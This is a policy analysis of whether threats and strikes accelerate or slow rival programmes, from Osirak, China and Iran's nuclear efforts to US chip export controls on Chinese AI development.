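In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a less suitable research reactor, usually called Osirak. According to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005), Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

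Israel tried sabotage first. Fields (2025), in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, recounts that Israel bombed the reactor core in 1979 while the core was awaiting shipment in a French port. Israeli agents may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the programme. France and Iraq carried on, and Iraq had received the reactor and its first fuel by July 1980. Two months later, Iranian jets raided the site but hit only secondary buildings.

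These attacks did not make Iraq give up the reactor, but there is little sign that they sped up work on a bomb either. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that no covert weapons programme existed before June 1981. Iraq had not set up, staffed or funded a separate organisation for one. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, but that account comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose honesty other insiders have challenged. Even if Saddam gave the order, his officials had done little to carry it out.

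### Iraq after the bombing

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor in less than two minutes. Saddam soon released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq would need a way to deter Israel. By September Jafar was working on a secret weapons programme.

Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons, so that international inspectors could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed but see nothing else. Reiter says the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their facilities and to build walls that would blow outwards and leave the rest of the structure standing.

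He also reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The figures of 7,000 scientists and $10 billion probably reflect what Iraq had built up by 1991 rather than Saddam's immediate reaction to the strike. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written after United Nations inspectors had uncovered the programme, values the equipment and personnel Iraq deployed between 1981 and 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion. The earlier $400 million may have covered a much shorter period, so comparing it with a decade's total may exaggerate the growth. And if Iraq had no weapons programme before the strike, the original 400 scientists were probably doing other nuclear research.

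More money and staff did not produce quick results in Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published in War on the Rocks, describes how scientists in Iraq's programme spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. The programme made more progress after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, took charge and began buying equipment abroad.

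Iraq pushed hardest for a nuclear weapon after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and a US-led coalition gathered against it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in September Iraq began a crash effort to recover enriched uranium from its reactor fuel, which was supposed to be under international safeguards. Iraq aimed to have a weapon by April 1991, but coalition bombing stopped the work in January.

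This is the clearest case of Iraq trying to finish before an attack. Iraq could speed up because it had fuel that it had left untouched for years. But the coalition was threatening Iraq over Kuwait, so stopping the nuclear work would not have made Saddam safe. A threat that the target could escape by stopping might have had a different effect.

### Whether the strike bought time

Defenders of the Israeli strike point out that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the strike had delayed the programme by up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett, in the most detailed defence that Reiter discusses, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved much harder for it to make.

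How much time this bought depends on how quickly Osirak could have produced plutonium. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, and estimates of the reactor's output varied widely:

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

All these times assume that nobody stopped Iraq. Reiter argues that somebody probably would have, since making enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians were always on site, and making extra plutonium would have used extra fuel, which France supplied. Iraq also hadn't solved several bomb design problems by 1991, which it would have faced with either material.

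American intelligence was divided on the effects of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's nuclear reactor. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (June 1983), the CIA judged that the strike had been a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a State Department assessment that the setback was temporary and that the strike might have done more harm than good.

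Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the strike on Osirak started a weapons programme but also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Whether Iraq got closer to a bomb than it otherwise would have depends on what Saddam would have done without the strike. He was already at war with Iran and had spoken of wanting a bomb, so he might have started a secret programme a few years later anyway, with scientists trained on the reactor. In that case the strike could have delayed him. If he would otherwise not have pursued a bomb, the strike caused the programme Israel wanted to prevent. There is much better evidence that the strike increased Iraq's effort than that it brought Iraq closer to a bomb.

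### Other attacks on nuclear facilities

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled a data set of every known strike on nuclear facilities since 1941, including those in Iraq, and added cases in which a state seriously considered a strike but decided against it. They examined what led states to attack and whether each of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb.

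Peacetime attacks delayed nuclear programmes modestly. Wartime attacks delayed them less, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important facilities were. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes, on Iraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. The evidence for delay therefore rests on very few cases, and Reiter disputes one of them.

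Both peacetime strikes hit programmes concentrated in one place. A strike can make foreign suppliers less willing to help, as when France declined to rebuild Osirak. Attacks worked best when the target was still far from a bomb, which is also when they are hardest to justify under international law.

The study measured delay, so it cannot show whether the targets wanted a bomb more afterwards. The attacked programmes were also unusual. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack if they expected the target to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Targets like these may be more likely than other governments to respond to an attack with defiance.

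*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with little nuclear technology may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. A state that can already make its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, recovers faster and has more officials and scientists with an interest in continuing, so an attack could speed up its pursuit of a bomb. The brief presents this as a plausible hypothesis, since there have been too few attacks to test it properly.

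### China in the 1960s

China's programme is a better test of threats on their own, because nobody bombed it. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the American side in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action to stop a Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and on 16 October China tested its first bomb.

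China kept to a timetable it had set before the American discussions of 1963 and 1964, most of which were secret in any case. John Lewis and Xue Litai show in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) that Mao Zedong approved a plan in November 1962 to hold the test within about two years. The test's timing therefore doesn't show that China hurried to finish before the Americans could act.

Fear of attack may have affected the last few weeks of China's programme before its first nuclear test. According to Chinese accounts, leaders considered in September 1964 whether to test at once or wait until they had built nuclear facilities farther inland, where they would be harder to attack. Mao chose to test early, arguing that the bomb was meant to frighten people. This fits the idea that a threatened country will try to finish before a rival can strike, but the device was almost ready, so the choice is weak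 evidence of whether a threat can speed up years of research.

China also began moving industry into its interior. In 1967 it started digging an underground plutonium plant, known as 816, into a mountain near Chongqing, but abandoned it unfinished in 1984. In this case, protecting the plant from attack slowed China down, because the work absorbed labour and money without producing any plutonium.

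The Soviet threats of 1969 were much more explicit. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities, and in September a journalist with links to Soviet intelligence hinted in a London newspaper that Moscow might do so. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb by then, but it was still in danger because it had few bombs and few ways of delivering them to Soviet cities.

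China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, and they agreed to negotiate over the border. The pressure therefore seems to have worked on the border dispute, but its effect on the nuclear programme is much harder to see. China carried out eight nuclear tests from 1966 to 1969 and five from 1970 to 1973. Two of the eight took place in late September 1969, but a nuclear test takes months to prepare, so the August warning could not have prompted them.

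The number of tests is only a rough measure of pace, because a country can produce more warheads while testing less. The Cultural Revolution also disrupted Chinese science during these years. The record does not show that the Soviet threats either sped up or slowed down the programme.

### Programmes that never began

Iraq and China appear in histories of nuclear threats because they pursued the bomb. A government that considered a programme but dropped the idea for fear of punishment might leave no record. Nicholas Miller argues in "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014) that overlooking such cases makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

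American laws passed in the late 1970s made sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons much more credible. Miller compared countries' decisions from 1950 to 2000 and examined the record of American sanctions, with detailed studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes. He finds that since the laws changed, sanctions have been poor at halting programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting. They mainly deter countries that depend on the United States for trade or protection, because those countries have the most to lose. The states that start anyway tend to be isolated, so sanctions have little effect on them.

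Suppose 40 governments would build a bomb if nobody threatened sanctions, and 30 of them depend heavily on the United States:

| | Dependent | Independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would build without a threat | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Never start because of the threat | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Start anyway | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Stop after sanctions | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Sanctions prevented 28 of 40 potential programmes and ended two of the 12 that started, a success rate of 75 per cent. A historian can see only the 12 that started, so sanctions appear to work 17 per cent of the time.

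The same problem can exaggerate how often threats cause acceleration. Suppose five of the 12 visible programmes sped up because of the threat. A study of those programmes would find that 42 per cent accelerated, but the share across all 40 governments would be 12.5 per cent.

Crediting threats for every state without a bomb would be just as misleading. If 20 of the 28 governments that never started would have stayed out anyway, the threat changed the outcome in only 10 of the remaining 20 cases, or 50 per cent. To distinguish states that were deterred from those that would have stayed out anyway, researchers have to compare similar states that faced different risks of sanctions, as Miller tries to do. They still cannot rule out that dependent states had other reasons for restraint, such as American protection that made a bomb less useful.

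Dependence can also help stop a programme that has already begun. South Korea in the 1970s, and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s, gave up weapons work under American pressure. Both had started before the laws changed, and both relied on the United States for their defence. Stopping was much safer for them than it would have been for Iraq, because they remained under the protection of the state that was threatening them.

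China and the United States have both been building frontier AI for years, so, based on Miller's findings, sanctions would be unlikely to make either stop. But neither has begun an intelligence recursion, so a threat against one would still be deterrence. How well it worked would depend on how much the target relied on the country making the threat.

### Iran before the strikes of June 2025

Iran has slowed its nuclear programme under some kinds of pressure and sped it up under others. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that it had halted its work on weapon design in 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after outsiders exposed its secret nuclear activities. It kept the ability to enrich uranium. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent that weapons normally use. Fields notes that the International Atomic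 Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, was certifying Iran's compliance when President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018.

Iran began to exceed the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in 2019. After assassins killed its leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020, parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent, which began in January 2021. In April an explosion damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and, two days after the explosion, announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent.

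These are unusually clear cases of acceleration soon after an attack. Iran could respond so quickly because it already had centrifuges and trained staff whose work the agreement had limited. But talks on restoring the agreement began in the same month as the explosion, so Iran may also have sped up to gain something to bargain with.

Threats alone had a less obvious effect. The IAEA's reports give the following figures for uranium enriched to 60 per cent:

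| Date | Stock | Average increase per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2024 | 182.3 kg | – |
| 8 February 2025 | 274.8 kg | 26 kg |
| 17 May 2025 | 408.6 kg | 41 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 36 kg |

Iran's production rose sharply after December 2024, when it expanded enrichment at the underground Fordow plant after the IAEA's board formally rebuked it. At the end of March 2025, Trump threatened to bomb Iran if it didn't agree to a deal. The average for February to May covers weeks before and after his threat, so it could hide a small change, but it is close to what the December expansion would have produced anyway. The final figure is partly an estimate. American intelligence agencies still judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

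### Iran after the strikes

After the Osirak strike, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction (Berenji, 2025, *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*). Benjamin Netanyahu announced strikes on Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iranian and American officials had been due to hold another round of talks on 15 June, so Iran learned that negotiating did not guarantee its safety.

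Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities were unlikely to work well, because Iran had spread them out, might have secret ones and had the experts to rebuild. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated that the 2025 strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

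Iran's most visible response was to restrict inspections. In early July it suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors then left the country. Some returned in August to the Bushehr power station, and in September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. United Nations sanctions returned later that month. By its November report, the agency had visited some undamaged facilities but still had no access to the three bombed sites and couldn't verify the uranium stock. Iran ended the Cairo arrangement after the IAEA's board demanded information.

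Iran's declared policy changed much less than its treatment of inspectors. The country remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, denied wanting a bomb and insisted on its right to enrich. In November 2025 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that no enrichment was taking place because the facilities had been attacked. That may have been true, but a government building a bomb in secret would have said the same.

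The missing stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent matters most. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if Iran enriches it further, so the full stock would be enough for about ten. Without inspections, outsiders could not establish how much of it survived, where it was or whether Iran had installed centrifuges somewhere new. Satellites can show trucks and tunnels, but not how enriched the uranium in a container is. Even an inspection of every known site would not reveal whether Iran's leaders had secretly decided to build a weapon.

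The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026, in the war in which Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres. The effect of the first strikes is now even harder to isolate, because anything Iran does could be a response to either campaign. In Debs and Monteiro's model, poor information can lead a state to attack on suspicion, and Iran's restrictions on inspectors left its enemies with very little information.

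### From reactors to data centres

Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis about advanced programmes gives reason to doubt that threats would slow AI development. China and the United States both have thousands of skilled AI engineers who could rebuild after an attack, so in this respect they resemble Iran in 2025 more than Iraq in 1981. Iraq needed a decade to assemble its programme, and in August 1990 it still had only one working centrifuge.

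Saddam could take a physicist out of prison and put him to work on a bomb, but private companies build most frontier AI, and they have to keep investors, insurers and employees who can leave. A threat to bomb data centres might scare some of them off even if the companies' government wanted to go faster, much as the Osirak strike discouraged French suppliers. But the government could also replace the lost money and take control of the work. The threat could then turn a commercial project into a secret national one, much as the Osirak strike turned a loosely organised research effort into a secret national project.

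Civilian and military uses overlap in both nuclear technology and AI. Iraq could manage without a research reactor, but banks, hospitals and businesses increasingly rely on the kinds of data centres that developers use to train AI. A state therefore loses much more by stopping AI development, and an attack on data centres would harm many more bystanders. The same commercial ties could make sanctions more effective, since Miller finds that states with more to lose are easier to deter.

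A nuclear test also gives a bomb programme a clear finishing point. When China tested its first weapon in 1964, its leaders and its rivals all knew that it had succeeded. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so a state racing to become safe from attack might not know when it had done so, which weakens the case for hurrying. Its rival might not know when it was too late to attack, and could strike early to be sure of acting in time.

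The biggest difference may be that AI is easier to copy. Bombing a data centre can destroy the chips needed to run a model, but its developer may already have copied the weights to another site. Iran's missing uranium raises a similar problem, because a small, valuable product can survive the destruction of the plants that made it. But uranium is limited, while a developer can make as many copies of a model as it likes. An attacker that wanted to stop a particular model would therefore have to act before training finished, when it would know least about what the model could do.

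## What China did under chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the chips and chipmaking machines that companies can sell to China. This is the only large case so far of one state acting to slow another's AI development. It is imperfect evidence about threats, because Washington mostly imposed the restrictions without first telling Beijing how it could avoid them.

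### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Stopped sales of the best AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of many chipmaking tools | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which exchange data with other chips more slowly |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20, which has much less computing power |
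| December 2024 | Added high-speed memory, more tools and about 140 companies | China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia stopped shipping it |
| July 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 again | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 | Beijing let in only a few |
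| November 2026 | Restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad | Too early to tell |

A broader rule from January 2025 would have required licences for AI chips almost worldwide, but it never took effect in practice. The Trump administration suspended enforcement that May and formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

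Beijing turned down most of the H200 chips Washington offered. The H200 is roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging H200 export applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. By May it had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies held back from buying after guidance from their government, which was encouraging them to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones.

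In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, said that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing approved some deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

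By late 2026, Beijing was keeping out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Kessler, at the US Commerce Department, had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

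Chinese companies could still use better chips by renting them in other countries. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Hardly any H200s had reached the mainland by then, so much of that money probably paid for chips elsewhere.

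The November 2026 rule mainly targets this route, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than developers use to train frontier models.

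### Denial without a demand

Under a conditional threat, the target knows what it must do to avoid harm. Under the 2022 controls, China had no stated way to get the chips back. After the November 2026 rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Chinese companies could not have counted on getting the chips even if they had stopped training frontier models.

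Washington has already imposed the chip export controls, and they leave China nothing to gain by complying. China could only choose how to adapt, whether by making its own chips, smuggling foreign ones or getting more out of those it had. Its choices are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a threat it could avoid by slowing its AI development.

The prospect of further controls did work like a threat. In August 2023, two months before the second round of controls, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. The companies were buying early in case of a ban, much as a threatened country might hurry to finish a project before an attack, and they got computing power sooner than they would otherwise have wanted it.

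Washington also made one demand that Beijing could meet. In October 2022 it warned that it would blacklist Chinese companies if their government kept blocking American checks on how they used American goods. China allowed checks, and in December the United States removed about 25 Chinese companies from its list of unverified buyers. Allowing the checks was a small concession with a clear reward, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to larger demands.

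### The claim that the controls sped China up

CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* argues that American pressure appears to be accelerating Chinese innovation. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said much the same for years. He called the controls a failure in 2025, according to the Slovak magazine Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. He said they had pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips and Beijing towards aggressive investment, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Huang had billions of dollars of sales at stake, unlike others who make the argument.

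The argument relies on state funding, domestic chip output, purchasing orders, efficient models and the open release of models. All five grew after 2022, but most were already growing before then.

China set up its national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then raised a second fund of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. If the third had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, roughly 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) less than it was. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two earlier funds, and the second was raised after American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. But China had a large chip programme before anyone restricted AI chips. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, had set a goal of making 70 per cent of core components and materials at home by 2025.

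Official figures for chip output show no surge after the controls. China made about 102 billion integrated circuits in 2014, 359 billion in 2021 and 451 billion in 2024. Growth averaged 20 per cent a year before the controls and 8 per cent after them. But the figures include cheap chips for cars and washing machines, and a pandemic boom inflated the 2021 total, so output of AI chips could have grown rapidly without showing up in them.

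The evidence favours the claim more for advanced chips, although here too China had a head start. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019, and analysts found in July 2022 that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was already making chips with a fairly advanced 7-nanometre process. The fall in Nvidia's share suggests that Chinese suppliers expanded a great deal after that. But their output was still small in 2025. Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Some independent estimates of Huawei's output are much higher, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked.

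Beijing was also directing purchases before the controls. In 2019 it told government offices to replace foreign computer equipment within three years, 30 per cent of it in 2020, 50 per cent in 2021 and the rest in 2022. Under the controls, it began to steer private companies' purchases of AI chips as well. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, according to Financial Express, though Washington had cleared them to buy many times more. The controls probably contributed to this, because American supplies had become unreliable and there was less to lose by giving them up. But Beijing's orders slow AI development in the short run, since they leave developers with fewer good chips.

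The best-known efficient model is DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s and estimated that renting them for the final run cost about $5.6 million. The scarcity of chips gave DeepSeek a strong reason to economise, but developers everywhere were becoming more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too.

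Chinese developers were already releasing models openly before the controls. Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu published the weights of GLM-130B, a large language model, in August 2022. Open releases grew quickly afterwards. Alibaba alone released more than 100 open-weight models in one family in 2024.

### A study of open models and American policy

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models. It counts how often people copied each project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into their own accounts, and compares the counts in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

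Developers associated with China made 0.143 more copies per project per week of projects related to large language models, while those associated with the United States made 0.012 more. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra copy a week for every eight projects. Jin and colleagues also compared these projects with others unrelated to language models, so that a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub would not be mistaken for a response to the controls.

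Several features of the design make it hard to attribute the rise to American policy:

- They inferred a developer's country from the time of day. Activity up to hour 17 counted as Chinese and later activity as American. If the clock is universal time, as it normally is in GitHub's records, the "Chinese" hours include the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York.
- They measured changes from the week before each event. The October 2022 controls came at the end of a week-long Chinese public holiday, so a return to work could look like a reaction. The comparison with other projects should remove some of this effect, since the holiday affected those too.
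- DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. Programmers may have been responding to new models and not to Washington.
- The CHIPS and Science Act mainly subsidised American chipmaking and did not take any AI chips away from China.

Even a perfect version of this test would measure only a burst of interest among programmers over a few weeks. It could not show that a company like Alibaba opened its models because of the controls, or that Chinese AI advanced faster as a result. Jin and colleagues say only that containment is "associated" with the growth of open AI. They also find Chinese policies favouring openness as early as 2015, and note that both countries had adopted such policies before the controls tightened.

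They also report that China gained on the United States in the number of papers about efficient AI after 2022. But they subtract one country's count from the other's, so growth in Chinese research as a whole would produce the same pattern. For example, if Chinese papers on every subject rose from 100 to 200 a quarter and American ones from 100 to 130, the Chinese lead in efficiency papers would grow even if nobody changed subject. The data also begin in 2022, so they cover only three quarters before the October controls.

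### What happened to firms under sanctions

Older American restrictions affected some firms and products but not others, which gives researchers a better comparison. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, studies a 2007 rule on goods with military uses. Washington had planned to restrict 77 types of product but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. Chinese firms that relied on the restricted products imported far less of them. Their research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patenting by 41 per cent compared with firms that relied on the 18 dropped products.

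This is the best evidence that denial can stimulate a target's research, but it covers only imports of particular goods, some of which may have been fairly easy for firms to replace. Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace.

Studies of the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign companies, disagree with one another:

| Study | Effect on listed Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Fewer and weaker patents |
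| Hayakawa and Yang | No increase in research spending |
| Albertson and colleagues | Lower revenue, employment and assets |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | More patents and research spending |

Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling*, attribute the fall in patents mainly to the loss of American collaborators. Firms that already had many patents suffered less. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022, while Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) looked at finances across a larger set of companies. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found the opposite of Cao and colleagues, but it covers companies on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, which may find it easier than others to raise money or win subsidies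 when Washington blacklists them. Patents are also a doubtful measure of innovation, because a firm can file more of them to qualify for state support without inventing anything important.

The gains seem clearer for firms that sell replacements. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that when Washington blacklisted a Chinese company, the shares of its Chinese suppliers rose about 3.5 per cent more than expected, while those of its American suppliers fell about 2.9 per cent. Innovation then increased among the Chinese suppliers, led by state-owned firms.

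Most of this evidence predates the AI boom, which makes later comparisons harder. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased research spending and patenting more than a comparable group, but it suggests that these companies may simply have been well placed to profit from demand for AI chips. None of these studies measures how the controls affected the pace of Chinese frontier AI.

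### Scarce computing power

Chinese developers have often described the shortage of chips as their main problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's difficulty was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it had received less training. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

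Chinese developers may exaggerate a chip shortage to excuse weak results or win help from Beijing, but other figures also suggest one. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, although Epoch's data covered only a fraction of them. American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones even without the export controls, so these do not explain the whole difference.

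The gap between individual chips is easier to attribute to US export controls. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the controls left a 23.6-fold performance gap between restricted and unrestricted Nvidia chips, and that the H200 policy change could shrink it to about 3.5-fold. A Chinese company able to buy the same number of chips would then get almost seven times as much computing power. The Chinese government has given up most of that gain by keeping H200s out of the country.

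Chinese companies obtained some restricted chips despite the export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 of them into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese companies also had H800s they had bought legally before October 2023. A new rule could therefore take years to affect their models.

### How far Chinese models lag

Despite the shortage, Chinese models are not far behind. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Measures of the delay give a less dramatic picture:

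| Comparison | Approximate lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind the best models, to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| The same comparison since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average from 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| Two Chinese models on cyber tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |

The figures for open-weight models cover American and European models as well as Chinese ones, so they don't measure China alone. The apparent change from three months to four is small enough to be noise.

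A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability on difficult tasks. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 software-hacking tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. It completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would have been smaller for ordinary users.

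Without the controls, Chinese models might be seven months behind American ones, level with them, or ahead, so a short lag does not show that the controls failed, let alone that they sped China up. Chinese developers can also learn from American models by distillation. This lets them catch up with less computing power but makes it harder to take the lead.

### Faster chips, slower AI

The evidence is easier to reconcile if we separate companies that make chips from companies that use them. A ban on foreign chips protects Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor and guarantees them customers, but it also deprives Chinese AI developers of chips they need.

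In a hypothetical year without controls, China would add 100 units of AI computing power, 90 of them imported and 10 made at home. With controls, imports fall to 30, and domestic output rises to 30 to fill part of the gap. China's chipmakers have tripled their output, but its AI developers have 40 per cent less new computing power. Whether the controls appear to have worked or backfired therefore depends on whether one looks only at AI developers or only at the chip industry.

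Export controls can reduce China's chip supply at first and increase it later. Suppose, as an invented example, that annual supply starts at 100 units without controls and grows by 30 per cent a year. With controls, China starts with 30 units of domestic output and 30 of imports, and only domestic output grows. If it grows by 60 per cent a year, total supply is lower than it would have been without controls for five years and higher from the sixth. If it grows by 45 per cent, this takes 11 years. Two people who agree about everything China has done so far could therefore disagree about the controls. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years should care most about the early shortage, while someone who expects it in 20 should worry more about China's future chip industry.

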